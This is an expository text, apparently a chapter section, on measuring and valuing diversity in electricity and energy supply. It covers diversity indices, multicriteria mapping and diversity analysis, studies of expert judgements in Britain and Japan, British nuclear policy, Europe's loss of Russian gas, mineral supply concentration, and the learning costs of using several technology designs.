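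(Σ pᵢ(Σ zᵢⱼpⱼ)^(a−1))^(1/(1−a))

The inner sum is the average similarity between option *i* and the whole system. The result is at least 1 and at most the number of options (*Spread*, 2012).

If similarity is 1 minus distance and *a* is 2, the formula reduces to 1/(1 − 2D). The effective number is then 1.15 for X, 2.14 for Y and 1.17 for Z. Although X contains three fuels, it is hardly more diverse than a single fuel.

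The ranking of X and Z by effective number depends on *a*. X stays at 1.15 for every value of *a*, because its options have equal shares and are equally distant from one another. Z falls from 1.39 at *a* = 0 to 1.14 at *a* = 3, and approaches 1.09 as *a* grows without limit. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) recommends calculating the result for *a* = 0, 1, 2 and infinity, which would at least show that the ranking changes.

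The ranking also depends on how distance is converted to similarity. *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) uses the formula z = e^(−ud), where the analyst chooses the scaling factor *u*. With *u* = 1 and *a* = 2, X scores 1.14 and Z scores 1.11, so X now ranks higher although the shares and distances have not changed.

### Known attributes and unknown failures

All measures of disparity rely on attributes that analysts know about, but a hedge against ignorance has to work against failures that nobody has foreseen. A better formula cannot remove this problem. The hedge depends on the chance that one technology survives when another fails, and the distance between their attributes is only a proxy for that chance.

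Two technologies that differ in most known respects are probably less likely to share an unknown weakness, because a failure has to act through some attribute of a technology, such as its fuel, its materials, its suppliers or the rules it operates under. But this depends on which attributes analysts compare. Someone who compared several CFCs only by boiling point and by the machines they ran in could have rated them as very different, although all of them contained the chlorine that damages ozone. Analysts can test whether their rankings change when they use different lists of attributes, but only with attributes that someone has already thought of.

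Analysts can calculate how large a hidden weakness would have to be to overturn a ranking. Suppose half of each source's failures come from a hidden cause that disables every source in the portfolio at once, and the known distances correctly describe the other half. The true distances, and therefore D, are then half the calculated values. For Y, D would fall from 0.267 to 0.133. If the same is true of every portfolio, the ranking does not change, but all of them are less safe than they looked.

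A hidden weakness changes the ranking only if it affects some portfolios more than others. Y would become less diverse than X only if a hidden cause that X's fuels do not share accounted for more than three-quarters of the failures of Y's sources. Z would fall below X if such a cause accounted for a tenth of the failures of Z's sources. Y's lead over X can therefore hold even when much about the sources is unknown, but Z's lead is too small to base a decision on.

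## Weighing diversity against performance when experts disagree

A measure such as D can show that one electricity system is more diverse than another, but not how much extra cost or pollution the diversity is worth. Experts disagree about that, about how well each technology performs, and about how different the technologies are. Stirling interviews experts separately, using a method called multicriteria mapping. He then uses multicriteria diversity analysis to calculate the best mix of technologies under each person's judgements, and compares the mixes.

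### Multicriteria mapping

Researchers begin with a goal that people of different views can share, such as meeting a country's electricity needs, and a short list of *core options* for reaching it. Every participant must judge the core options, so that researchers can compare the answers. In *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025) suggest using about six core options and advise researchers to ask which obvious option the list leaves out. Each interview takes two to three hours.

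Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki (2009), in *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan*, illustrate the steps with a specialist who compared ways of generating electricity. The core options were nuclear power, coal and wind. The specialist added gas, because Britain relied on it, and chose four criteria: worker safety, public health, climate and cost. The specialist also set a principle, which rules options out instead of scoring them. No option could risk a single accident that cost more than £15 billion or killed more than 10,000 people, and this excluded nuclear power.

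The specialist next scored each option twice on each criterion, from 1 (bad) to 10 (good), once under pessimistic assumptions and once under optimistic ones. The specialist then gave each criterion a weight. A weight applies to the gap between the worst and best scores on a criterion, so someone who cares more about safety than money might still give cost the larger weight if the options are almost equally safe but differ greatly in price.

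| | Worker safety | Public health | Climate | Cost | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 20 | 12 | 40 | |
| Gas | 5–6 | 7–8 | 3–5 | 7–8 | 58–88 |
| Wind | 5–6 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 5–7 | 39–84 |
| Coal | 4–5 | 4–5 | 1–3 | 6–7 | 20–50 |
| Nuclear | 5–6 | 3–8 | 9–10 | 5–6 | Ruled out |

The software calculates the overall figures by rescaling each column so that its worst score is 0 and its best is 1, multiplying the rescaled scores by the weights and adding the results. Under pessimistic assumptions, gas scores 10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.67 + 12 × 0.22 + 40 × 0.67, or about 48 out of a possible 82 (58 percent).

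Finally, the specialist reviewed the ranks. Gas came first, but its score range overlaps with most of wind's, so either could be the better option on the specialist's own judgements. Without the accident principle, nuclear power would have scored 19–63 and come third. The University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping* explains that participants can change anything at this point, though they have to justify their scores with evidence.

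Researchers then compare the experts' views without merging them into one. Suppose one expert scores nuclear at 90, gas at 60 and wind at 20, and another scores nuclear at 20, gas at 60 and wind at 90. The averages are 55, 60 and 55. Gas may be a sensible compromise, but the averages would look the same if both experts had thought the three options were nearly equal.

Stirling and Mayer (1999), in *Rethinking risk*, used the method on genetically modified oilseed rape at the height of Britain's dispute over such crops. Twelve people from government, universities, industry and campaign groups compared six core options: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming and three ways of regulating modified crops. They added 18 more options and chose 117 criteria in total. Official assessments left out some of every participant's criteria, including those of participants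 from government and industry.

Organic farming did better than genetically modified crops on environmental criteria across a wide range of views. It also tended to rank highest overall, though people disagreed more about that. Voluntary controls on modified crops were government policy at the time, but only the government's advisers preferred them to legal controls. Technical uncertainty and differences in how people weighted the criteria explained some of the disagreement, but most of it came from what people chose to consider and how they measured it, so a researcher who had fixed the criteria in advance would have missed much of the dispute.

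Stirling and Mayer's *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001) used twelve hand-picked participants. Such a sample cannot show how common a view is, but it was enough to support the paper's narrower conclusion that regulators' procedures neglect many possible kinds of impact. All twelve were specialists or representatives of interest groups. In *Deliberative Mapping*, Burgess, Stirling and colleagues later brought ordinary citizens and specialists into the same appraisal.

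### Adding diversity to the scores

People on every side of the crop dispute liked the idea of a mixture of farming methods. But multicriteria mapping scores options one at a time, and if only those scores matter, the best mix is always 100 percent of the option with the highest score. Stirling therefore adds a second term for diversity:

V = Σ pᵢrᵢ + δ Σ (dᵢⱼ)^α(pᵢpⱼ)^βιᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of option *i* in the mix, and rᵢ is its overall score, the weighted sum of its scores on each criterion. The first sum is the average performance of the mix. The second is the general diversity formula with an extra factor, ιᵢⱼ, for interactions between options. The coefficient δ (delta) sets how much diversity counts compared with performance. When the exponents and the interaction factors are all 1, the value of the system is its average score plus δ times D.

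Suppose gas scores 0.8 on performance, wind 0.7 and nuclear power 0.5, and any two of them are 0.5 apart. If the mix starts as all gas, moving a small share to wind lowers performance by 0.1 per unit moved and adds 0.5δ for diversity, so the best mix includes wind once δ is above 0.2. It also includes nuclear power once δ is above 1.

| δ | Gas (%) | Wind (%) | Nuclear (%) | Average score | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
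| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 36 | 34 | 30 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The fall in the average score is the diversity premium. At a δ of 4 it is 0.11.

Stirling treats δ as a matter of judgement and calculates the best mix for every value of it. For someone who wants diversity only as a hedge, though, δ can be derived from the average loss. If losses grow with the square of the share that fails, the earlier formula for the average loss becomes *Lq*(1 − 2D), where *q* is each technology's chance of failing and *L* is how bad it would be to lose everything, measured on the same scale as the scores. Subtracting this loss from the average score has the same effect on the choice of mix as adding 2*Lq*D, so δ equals 2*Lq*. If *q* is 10 percent, a δ of 4 suits someone who thinks losing the whole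 supply would be 20 times as bad as going from a perfect score to zero, and a δ of 0.4 suits someone who thinks it would be twice as bad. Under ignorance nobody knows *q*, so the formula cannot determine what δ should be, but it can show when a proposed value is extreme.

The interaction factor is normally 1. An expert can raise it for two options that help each other, such as wind and hydropower that fills in when the wind drops, or lower it for two that interfere with each other. Because δ multiplies this factor, the benefit of pairing hydropower with wind disappears from the formula when δ is zero, even though someone who does not care about diversity would benefit just as much from the pairing.

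Experts can also set constraints, such as a maximum share for one option or for a group of options that depend on the weather, and these can affect the mix as much as δ does. If gas in the example could supply no more than 40 percent, the best mix at a δ of zero would be 40 percent gas and 60 percent wind, so a mix can look diverse even when nobody has put any value on diversity.

### Nine experts in Britain and Japan

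Stirling first demonstrated the calculation in 1998 on a hypothetical British electricity system. Yoshizawa and colleagues were the first to try it with real experts, interviewing four in Britain and five in Japan in November and December 2007. The nine included academics, heads of research institutes, a utility executive and a councillor in a Japanese ministry. Yoshizawa's team gave them data on costs, emissions, land use and jobs, which the experts could change or ignore.

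The experts chose between 5 and 14 criteria each, and weighted them very differently. One British academic gave cost twice the weight of climate change, while a former energy executive who advised the British government gave climate change five times the weight of cost. These are the results for seven of the nine:

| Expert | Rated highest | Best mixes as δ rises |
|---|---|---|
| British academic | Wind, hydro | Gas and coal with carbon capture lead at first, because of limits on better options; wind later drops out |
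| British government adviser | Hydro | Nuclear has a large share at first, because of tight limits on renewables |
| British utility executive | Nuclear | 95% nuclear and 5% fuel cells at first, then many options |
| Head of a Japanese public institute | Liquefied natural gas | Liquefied natural gas drops out |
| Head of a Japanese private institute | Solar, wind, geothermal, biomass | Solar panels lead throughout; wind drops out |
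| Japanese engineer | Coal, nuclear | Natural gas never enters |
| Japanese ministry councillor | Solar, wind | Almost no change, because the limits add up to nearly 100% |

Several experts were puzzled when a good option disappeared as diversity became more important. This happened partly because D can be higher when an intermediate option is left out. Suppose gas and wave power are at a distance of 1 from each other, and wind is at a distance of 0.5 from both. Half gas and half wave power gives a D of 0.25, but equal thirds of gas, wave power and wind gives only 0.22. The software in the study squared the distances, which strengthens the effect by lowering the D for equal thirds to 0.17. Yoshizawa and colleagues recommend describing the options with more attributes, so that wind would have some distinguishing features.

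Despite these differences, most of the experts' scores separated renewables from conventional sources. In all nine cases, renewables also differed from one another at least as much as coal, oil and gas did. Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that official statistics understate diversity when they count "renewables" as one category beside coal, oil, gas and nuclear power. This is consistent with the argument for measures that do not depend on labels, though the comparison may exaggerate the differences among renewables. It used tree diagrams drawn with Ward's method, which tends to show larger groups as further apart, and the study included more renewables than fossil fuels.

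The British experts' mixes also had consistently larger shares of gas and wind, while the Japanese experts' mixes had more coal, nuclear power and hydropower. The two countries' resources may explain much of this. The Japanese experts also finished the interview much faster and left out many criteria, and the researchers thought they were less comfortable with subjective scoring, so some of the difference may come from how the experts approached the interview.

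As δ rose, the experts' mixes became more alike in their share of renewables. Yoshizawa and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that diversity helps people with different values to agree, but the formula itself produces some of the convergence. In the three-option example, a large enough δ gives every expert who accepts the same distances a mix near equal thirds, whatever the scores. The experts may be no closer to agreeing that so high a δ is worth the loss in performance.

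### How the results can mislead

The study counts performance scores twice, because the researchers also used them to calculate the distances between options. They based these distances on the fraction of each option's total score that came from each criterion. An option that scores badly on cost therefore loses performance but can gain diversity because its profile is unusual, even though being unusually expensive does little to hedge against ignorance.

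The same procedure can also hide real differences. Suppose gas scores 0.8 on cost and 0.4 on security, and oil scores 0.4 and 0.2. Gas scores twice as high on both, but each fuel gets two-thirds of its total from cost, so the calculated distance between them is zero. This may be why liquefied natural gas dropped out for two Japanese experts, who had rated it above oil on almost every criterion and considered it a different kind of fuel. Yoshizawa and colleagues write that extra attributes usually make little difference to the distances, yet they also expect extra attributes to stop options from dropping out. Experts could add attributes such as a fuel's origin, but few did.

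Criteria can also overlap. The British academic scored options on both public acceptability and community empowerment, and remarked that the two were related. An option that does well on one will probably do well on the other, and so get credit twice.

A person can also choose δ to suit a favored technology. In the three-option example, a supporter of nuclear power could argue for a δ of 4, which gives it a quarter of the supply, whereas a δ of 1 gives it nothing. Yoshizawa and colleagues mark the "mid point" at which performance and diversity contribute equally to the total, and some analysts might prefer it as a neutral-looking value. In the example it falls at a δ of about 4.2, with 25 percent nuclear power, but its position depends on where the score scale starts. Subtracting 0.5 from all three scores leaves the best mix for any given δ unchanged but moves the midpoint to a δ of about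 1.5, with 12 percent nuclear power.

The software reports exact shares, but the judgements behind them are much less exact. Experts gave pessimistic and optimistic scores, and the calculation used the middle of each range. When Yoshizawa and colleagues instead used the British academic's lowest scores for coal with carbon capture, that technology disappeared from every mix. At low δ, dividing the weight on cost by about three made coal with carbon capture dominant, and multiplying it by about three made gas dominant. The Japanese engineer doubted that anyone could directly compare more than two criteria at once. Even so, the differences between experts were usually larger than the effect of changing one expert's inputs, so averaging the nine experts' results would have hidden the largest source of variation.

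Yoshizawa and colleagues repeatedly acknowledge that nine people are far too few to establish what British or Japanese experts think. The study provides stronger evidence that busy specialists can complete such an analysis than that any particular electricity mix is preferable.

*Multicriteria diversity analysis* (Stirling, 2010) defends the method as a more transparent alternative to debates in which people use diversity for special pleading. The calculation does make special pleading harder, because diversity is a property of the whole system. A supporter of nuclear power who wants a δ of 4 must apply it to every option, which in the example also means accepting 35 percent wind. Anyone can see that nuclear power enters the best mix only when δ exceeds 1, and can ask why diversity should be worth that much.

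This defense works only if researchers publish the inputs and the reasons for them along with the mixes. The researchers in the British and Japanese study did not fully explore why experts set their limits, so readers cannot judge the tight limits on renewables that gave nuclear power its large share in the government adviser's mixes. The choice of core options can also go unnoticed. When a Japanese academic asked about including energy conservation, the researchers had neither the data nor a suitable version of the method to do so, and all the mixes they calculated included only ways of supplying electricity.

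## Using diversity in energy security policy

In the late 1980s, British ministers used diversity to justify supporting nuclear power, several years before energy analysts began to measure it. In December 1987, as the government prepared to privatize the electricity industry, the energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that nuclear power "makes a vital contribution to diversity" (Hansard 1987). By 1995 the government had decided that diversity did not justify public money for new reactors.

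### Diversity as an argument for nuclear power

In February 1988 the energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, announced a plan to break up the state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board and let private companies compete to generate power. But he also told Parliament that it would be irresponsible to rely on fossil fuels for all of Britain's electricity (Hansard, 1988), so the new law would require distribution companies to contract for a minimum share of non-fossil capacity. One reason he gave was the "abuse of monopoly power" by parts of the coal industry, presumably meaning the miners' union, whose year-long strike had ended in 1985.

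John Prescott, speaking for the opposition, asked why ministers would force companies to buy nuclear power while leaving coal to the market. Parkinson replied that coal would still be by far the biggest source. This was a fair answer on diversity grounds, because guaranteeing more of the dominant fuel makes a system less diverse. But it doesn't explain why the non-fossil share should be nuclear. In a written answer that May, Parkinson confirmed that renewables also qualified (Hansard, 1988), but he expected nuclear stations to provide most of the share in the early years. He also favored building six pressurized water reactors one after another to the same design, so a flaw in that design could have affected all six.

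### What the government was paying for diversity

Stirling's *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment* (1994) objected that ministers were relying on diversity in major decisions although the concept had no formal analytical basis. Diversity is a property of the whole mix, so a technology's contribution to it depends on what else is in use. An extra nuclear reactor makes a coal-dominated system more diverse, but it reduces diversity in a system like France's, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

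Stirling then used the Shannon index to calculate how much the government was implicitly willing to pay for diversity. The calculation divides the extra cost of a policy by the rise in the index it produces. Anyone who accepts the resulting price for one technology should accept it for the others too.

Suppose a system gets 80 percent of its electricity from coal, 15 percent from nuclear power and 5 percent from wind. The government pays an extra £100 million a year to move five percentage points from coal to nuclear power. With these invented figures, the same price per unit of diversity gives:

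| Where the five points go | Rise in Shannon index | Implied value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, from 15% to 20% | 0.075 | £100 million |
| Wind, from 5% to 10% | 0.118 | £158 million |
| Tidal power, from 0% to 5% | 0.187 | £251 million |

Sources with small shares gain most from support for diversity, so a government that subsidizes nuclear power for the sake of diversity should be willing to pay more per unit for renewables. Stirling considered the exercise provisional, but relevant to how the government's coming nuclear review should compare support for nuclear power and renewables.

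The calculation assumes that ministers paid the extra cost only for diversity. If half of it was for jobs or exports, the implied price of diversity halves, but wind is still worth 1.58 times as much as nuclear power. That ratio is more sensitive to how sources are labelled in the Shannon index, since offshore wind would get the same credit as tidal power if it were listed as a new source.

Rachel Western (1995) published a full-length reply to Stirling's paper in the same journal, *Energy Policy*. Later that year, the government announced after its nuclear review that it had found no compelling reason to think the market would fail to provide an appropriate level of diversity, and therefore no case for supporting new reactors on those grounds (Hansard, 1995). The Independent reported that the review also forecast that electricity from new nuclear stations would cost more than electricity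 from gas, and that it rejected a request for public money from the company Nuclear Electric.

Applying Stirling's method to this decision would put the government's willingness to pay for extra diversity at about zero. An implied price therefore shows what ministers were prepared to spend at a given time, but not what diversity is worth.

### Low-carbon electricity and diversity

After 1995 Britain moved rapidly toward gas. In 2003 the government adopted a target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 60 percent by mid-century, and some people worried about its effect on energy security. In *Diversity and Security in UK Electricity Generation*, Grubb, Butler and Sinden tested this concern by calculating the Shannon and Herfindahl-Hirschman indices for scenarios of Britain's future electricity supply. Grubb, Butler and Twomey (2006) published a later version in *Energy Policy*.

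The main data were government modelers' projections of the electricity mix at ten-year intervals from 2000 to 2050. The modelers considered three possible societies: one like the present, one with stronger environmental values and one with weaker ones. With no limit on emissions, diversity fell in all three because gas came to dominate the mix. With a 60 percent cut in emissions, diversity rose substantially in all three.

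Diversity did not rise steadily. In some scenarios it fell for a decade or more, as gas replaced coal and old nuclear stations before new renewables arrived. Cutting emissions by 60 percent also produced only slightly more diversity by 2050 than cutting them by 45 percent. The modelers met the tighter target by adding carbon capture to gas plants, which would still stop working if the gas supply failed.

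Scenarios from two other groups gave similar results:

| Scenario | Shannon index |
|---|---|
| Tyndall Centre: actual mix in 1998 | 0.75 |
| Tyndall Centre: four scenarios for 2050 with a 60% cut | 1.63–1.91 |
| Institute for Public Policy Research: business as usual in 2020, 10% renewables | 1.02 |
| Institute for Public Policy Research: three alternatives for 2020, 15–25% renewables | 1.42–1.57 |

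The Tyndall figures overstate the change because they combine all fossil fuels into one source but divide renewables into many. Splitting the 1998 fossil fuels equally between coal and gas would raise that year's index to about 1.2. The institute's figures have the opposite bias because they combine all renewables into one source but divide fossil fuels. Both sets still show more diversity with more renewables, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size.

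Measured diversity also depends on how analysts classify gas. Grubb and colleagues tried treating pipeline gas and liquefied natural gas, which arrives by ship, as two independent sources with equal shares from 2020. This split raises the Shannon index by 0.49 if gas supplies 70 percent of electricity, but by only 0.14 if gas supplies 20 percent. The low-carbon scenarios therefore lost much of their advantage in measured diversity. Cooke, Keppo and Wolf (2013), in *Diversity in theory and practice*, similarly found that each combination of index and categories gave a different history of diversity for a century of British renewable generation.

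Wind adds an independent source of energy but does not always blow. Grubb and colleagues counted all British wind as one source, because wind speeds 300 kilometers apart still had a correlation of more than 0.5. They found no hour in 15 to 20 years of records when the whole country was calm, but national wind output could still have been low at times, because turbines also produce little in light winds.

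By one estimate, 26 gigawatts of wind turbines could supply 20 percent of Britain's electricity. This would match the yearly output of about 9 gigawatts of conventional plants, but operators could safely retire only about 5 gigawatts of those plants, so they would need to keep or build about 4 gigawatts as backup. Wind could still help in a fuel shortage even if it was not blowing when demand peaked, because every windy day would save stored gas.

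Grubb and colleagues also suggest a more general reason why systems with many renewables tend to be diverse. Developers use the best sites first, so each renewable source becomes more expensive as it grows, and extra wind turbines are worth less when they all produce at the same time. Stirling's hypothetical 1998 exercise for Britain included this effect by capping wind from the best sites at 7 percent of supply. But such limits can change. None of the government scenarios had wind supplying much more than 20 percent of Britain's electricity, but by 2024 it supplied nearly 30 percent.

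### Paying for diversity through the market

Grubb and colleagues doubted the government's view that the market would provide enough diversity by itself. Everyone benefits from a more secure system, including people who do not pay for it. An investor who builds a plant for rare emergencies also has to trust the government to let prices rise high enough when one comes. Companies often copy their competitors' investments, because a shared mistake does less damage to any one company's position.

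Grubb and colleagues proposed a "concentration charge" on each unit of electricity, proportional to the square of its source's share of national supply. The charge per unit would be four times as high for a source with a 50 percent share as for one with 25 percent. This would discourage dependence on one or two fuels, but they thought it too weak to bring immature technologies to market.

Skea (2010), in *Valuing diversity in energy supply*, developed a related levy that can take account of disparity. If all technologies are equally different from one another, the levy depends only on market share. If some are more alike than others, the levy needs adjusting, because a technology also adds to the system's dependence on others like it.

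Stirling's D gives one way to make the adjustment. If δ is the value of diversity and similarity is 1 minus distance, companies have the right incentive when the levy on each unit is δ times its source's average similarity to the whole system. Suppose gas supplies 40 percent, coal 30 percent and wind 30 percent, gas and coal have a similarity of 0.6, and wind is completely different from both. The levy is then 0.58δ for gas, 0.54δ for coal and 0.30δ for wind, so the rate for coal is nearly twice the rate for wind, although their shares are equal.

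### Portfolios based on past prices

The economist Shimon Awerbuch championed a different approach, mean-variance portfolio theory, which investors developed for choosing shares. It compares mixes by their expected cost or return and by how much that varies. For two sources with shares w₁ and w₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a correlation of ρ between their costs, the variance of the mix is:

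σ² = w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂

Suppose the costs of coal and gas power each have a standard deviation of £10 per megawatt-hour. If their correlation is 0.8, an equal mix has a standard deviation of £9.50, only slightly lower than either source alone. If their correlation is zero, it falls to £7.10. Replacing the gas with a wind farm whose costs are fixed once it is built reduces it to £5. Wind can therefore be worth including even if it costs more on average.

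Awerbuch's approach is closer to Stirling's than it looks. If every source has the same standard deviation σ, and the distance between two sources is 1 minus the correlation of their costs, the variance of any mix is σ²(1 − 2D). This has the same form as the earlier formula for average squared loss. Under these assumptions, the two approaches differ only in that Awerbuch derives the distances from price records and Stirling derives them from the attributes of the technologies.

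Price records are a good guide when there are many observations, the market has changed little, and the decision covers only a few years. A company buying next winter's fuel is in roughly this position. Price records are a poor guide for new technologies, which have no record, and for dangers such as strikes or safety shutdowns that may never have affected past prices. Stirling adds that short time horizons and a single financial measure of success may excuse using probabilities in finance, but infrastructure decisions are often unique and hard to reverse.

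Researchers have used short price records to study power plants that last for decades. Adams and Jamasb, in *Optimal Power Generation Portfolios with Renewables*, used British prices from 2009 to 2013. Roques, Newbery and Nuttall (2008), in *Fuel mix diversification incentives in liberalised electricity markets*, used prices from 2001 to 2005, and most of that period came before Europe's carbon market opened in 2005.

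Roques and colleagues help to explain why companies kept choosing gas. Where gas plants set the price of electricity, a rise in the gas price also raises the electricity price, so the owner of a gas plant keeps much of its profit margin. A nuclear operator has stable costs, but its income rises and falls with the gas price. Building more gas plants can therefore be the low-risk choice for a company, but it leaves customers exposed to the gas price. This is strong evidence against the 1995 assumption that private investors would choose the diversity the country needed.

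Stirling, Awerbuch and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Full-spectrum portfolio and diversity analysis of energy technologies* to deal with both measurable risk and ignorance. A simple way to combine them is to subtract a penalty for variance from a mix's performance score and add a reward for diversity. The analyst would have to keep price correlations out of the distances between technologies, or the same protection would count twice.

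### Europe's loss of Russian gas

Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. During 2022, after invading Ukraine, it stopped most of its pipeline deliveries. A country's exposure depended on how much of its gas was Russian and how much gas it used. Germany bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia, and gas met about a quarter of its energy needs, so about 14 percent of its energy came from Russian gas. Finland also bought most of its gas from Russia, but gas met only about 6 percent of its energy needs. Spain used a lot of gas but bought little from Russia.

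A diversity index of electricity sources would not have shown how much Germany depended on gas, because the country used most of its gas for heating and industry. In 2021 Germany generated electricity from coal, wind, gas, nuclear, solar and biomass, with no source above about 30 percent. The Shannon index of this mix was about 2, roughly the level at which Grubb and colleagues consider a system quite secure.

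An index of gas suppliers would have shown the problem clearly. A supplier with a 55 percent share puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 3,000 on its usual scale of 0 to 10,000, and American regulators have treated anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The European Commission had also modeled a six-month halt in Russian gas in 2014, so European officials knew of the danger. The shock was therefore not a case of ignorance, and better measurement alone would not have prevented it.

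European Union rules required countries to check that they could meet peak gas demand if their largest single pipeline or other gas facility failed. This check did not cover the loss of a supplier that used several pipelines. Russia was such a supplier, and it could cut deliveries through all of them.

Europe found substitutes, at great expense. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022, about ten months after deciding to build one. Europeans also used about 18 percent less gas that winter than the average of the previous five years. The wholesale gas price rose from about €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to briefly above €300 in August 2022, when reactor outages in France had also reduced the supply of electricity. According to the think tank Bruegel, European Union governments set aside about €650 billion to protect households and companies from high energy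 prices. Much of this moved the cost from customers to taxpayers, so the total does not measure what greater diversity would have saved.

The crisis also showed that pipeline gas and liquefied gas are only partly independent. Shipments of liquefied gas could replace much of the missing pipeline gas, but European buyers had to outbid the rest of the world for them, which drove up the price of both. Britain bought very little Russian gas and still paid the higher price. Grubb and colleagues had warned of such knock-on effects, but a diversity index based on quantities cannot show them.

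### Minerals and equipment

Officials now also measure concentration in the supply of minerals and equipment. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that the three largest refining countries for each of the main energy minerals had an average combined share of 86 percent in 2024, up from about 82 percent in 2020. China was the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the agency studied. An electricity system can therefore look diverse by fuel while its wind turbines, solar panels and batteries depend on the same country.

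The European Union's benchmark for 2030 is that no single outside country should supply more than 65 percent of its consumption of any strategic raw material, at any stage of processing. This would prevent near-total dependence, but the limit is loose. A supplier with a 65 percent share would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 4,200, making the market more concentrated than Germany's gas market would have been if all its non-Russian gas had come from many small suppliers.

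Losing a supplier of minerals or equipment also affects a country differently from losing a supplier of fuel. Gas plants stop when their fuel runs out, whereas solar panels already on roofs keep working if imports of new ones stop. The shortage delays new construction and repairs, but the country has time to find other suppliers while existing panels keep running. An index that treats a 65 percent share of gas and a 65 percent share of solar panels as equally dangerous leaves out this difference.

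## Counting the scale, learning and standardization given up

A country that relies on several technologies makes or buys fewer units of each. It gives up savings from scale, learning and standardization, which can raise the cost of all the technologies.

*Economies of scale* come from spreading fixed costs over more output. If each power plant design costs €1 billion to develop and license, and a country builds ten plants, this adds €100 million to the cost of each plant with one design and €200 million with two. *Learning* grows with the total produced so far, as workers and suppliers get better at jobs they repeat. *Common standards* save money because plants of the same kind can share spare parts, operators trained at one plant can work at another, and inspectors do not have to study each plant from scratch.

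These savings are hard to separate in practice. Output usually grows along with experience, so a learning rate estimated from past costs probably includes some economies of scale. An analyst who adds a separate allowance for scale may count the same saving twice.

### What it costs to split production

The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If it is *R*, and the first unit costs *c*, the cost after *x* units is:

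cost = *c* × *x*^(−*b*), where *b* = −log₂(1 − *R*)

With a learning rate of 20 percent, each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 0.8. If two designs split the output equally, each is one doubling behind where a single design would have been, so a unit costs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much. With four designs and an equal split, each is two doublings behind, so a unit costs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as much.

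This calculation assumes that every design starts with no prior experience. Suppose instead that two designs each have 100 units in use around the world, and a country wants ten more. Buying five of each brings both designs to 105 units, whereas buying ten of one would bring that design to 110. At the same learning rate, splitting the order raises the cost by only about 1.5 percent. Diversity is therefore much cheaper for a small buyer of mature technologies than for a country developing its own, as long as experience gained abroad is useful at home.

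### When a second design is worth its cost

Suppose the normal cost of a system with one design is 1, and losing the whole system would cost 10. Each design has a chance *q* of a hidden flaw that disables it, independently of the other. Reserves can cover the loss of half the system, so a half-failure costs nothing. With a learning rate of 20 percent, the average costs are:

One design: 1 + 10*q*

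Two designs: 1.25 + 10*q*²

The second design pays for itself when 10*q*(1 − *q*) is more than 0.25, which happens once *q* exceeds about 2.6 percent. (It stops paying above 97.4 percent, when both designs are almost certain to fail.)

The result depends heavily on the reserves. If losses grow in proportion to the share of the system that fails, losing half costs 5, and two designs cost 1.25 + 10*q* on average, which is 0.25 more than one design whatever *q* is. If losses grow with the square of that share, losing half costs 2.5, and the break-even is about 5.3 percent. If the country had to build the reserves specially, at a cost of 0.1, the original break-even would rise from 2.6 to 3.6 percent.

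The learning rate matters as much. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, cite a review in which most measured rates were between 5 and 40 percent. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have rates near zero. With free reserves, the results are:

| Learning rate | Extra cost of two designs | Extra cost of four designs | Break-even chance of a flaw for two designs |
|---|---|---|---|
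| 5% | 5% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 25% | 56% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 67% | 178% | 7.2% |

Each further design is harder to justify. At a learning rate of 20 percent, going from two designs to four adds 0.31 to the cost, but it helps only when both of the first two would have failed. Even if reserves could cover the loss of three designs out of four, the two extra designs would be worth their cost only if *q* exceeded about 18 percent.

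A break-even is useful under ignorance because planners only have to judge whether *q* is above or below it, which is easier than estimating *q*. Here the break-even is 2.6 percent, or about one design in 39. Planners who cannot say whether *q* is 5 percent or 30 percent can still agree on a second design, because both figures are above the break-even. If they think *q* could be anywhere from 1 to 10 percent, the break-even does not decide the question, but they can look at how often operators have had to withdraw comparable designs because of an unforeseen flaw. For young technologies that record probably understates the danger, because some flaws have not had time to appear.

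Planners can also calculate how large a loss would justify a second design. If they believe *q* is about 1 percent, losing the whole system would have to cost more than about 25 times the normal cost. Engineers can often estimate the cost of losing the system without knowing what would cause the loss.

### Models of optimal diversity

Economists have modeled this trade-off more fully. David and Rothwell (1996), in *Standardization, diversity and learning*, studied it in nuclear power as a choice between learning by repeating one design and learning by comparing several. They blamed the lack of standardization in the United States for "ballooning" construction costs, and credited France's centralized industry with avoiding a similar rise.

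Suppose each design is equally likely to have a long-run cost of 1 or 1.4, and nobody can tell which without building some. A country that picks one design blindly will pay 1.2 on average. If it tries two and keeps the cheaper one, it will pay 1.1 on average after the trial. That gain can easily justify a short period of split production. But the country then has only one design, so it is protected only against flaws that appear during the trial, not one that appears 20 years later.

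*Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program* applies David and Rothwell's trade-off to China around 2000, when vendors from China, France, Canada and Russia were supplying reactors at four sites. China chose this variety partly because it had difficulty financing the plants, not purely for what it could learn.

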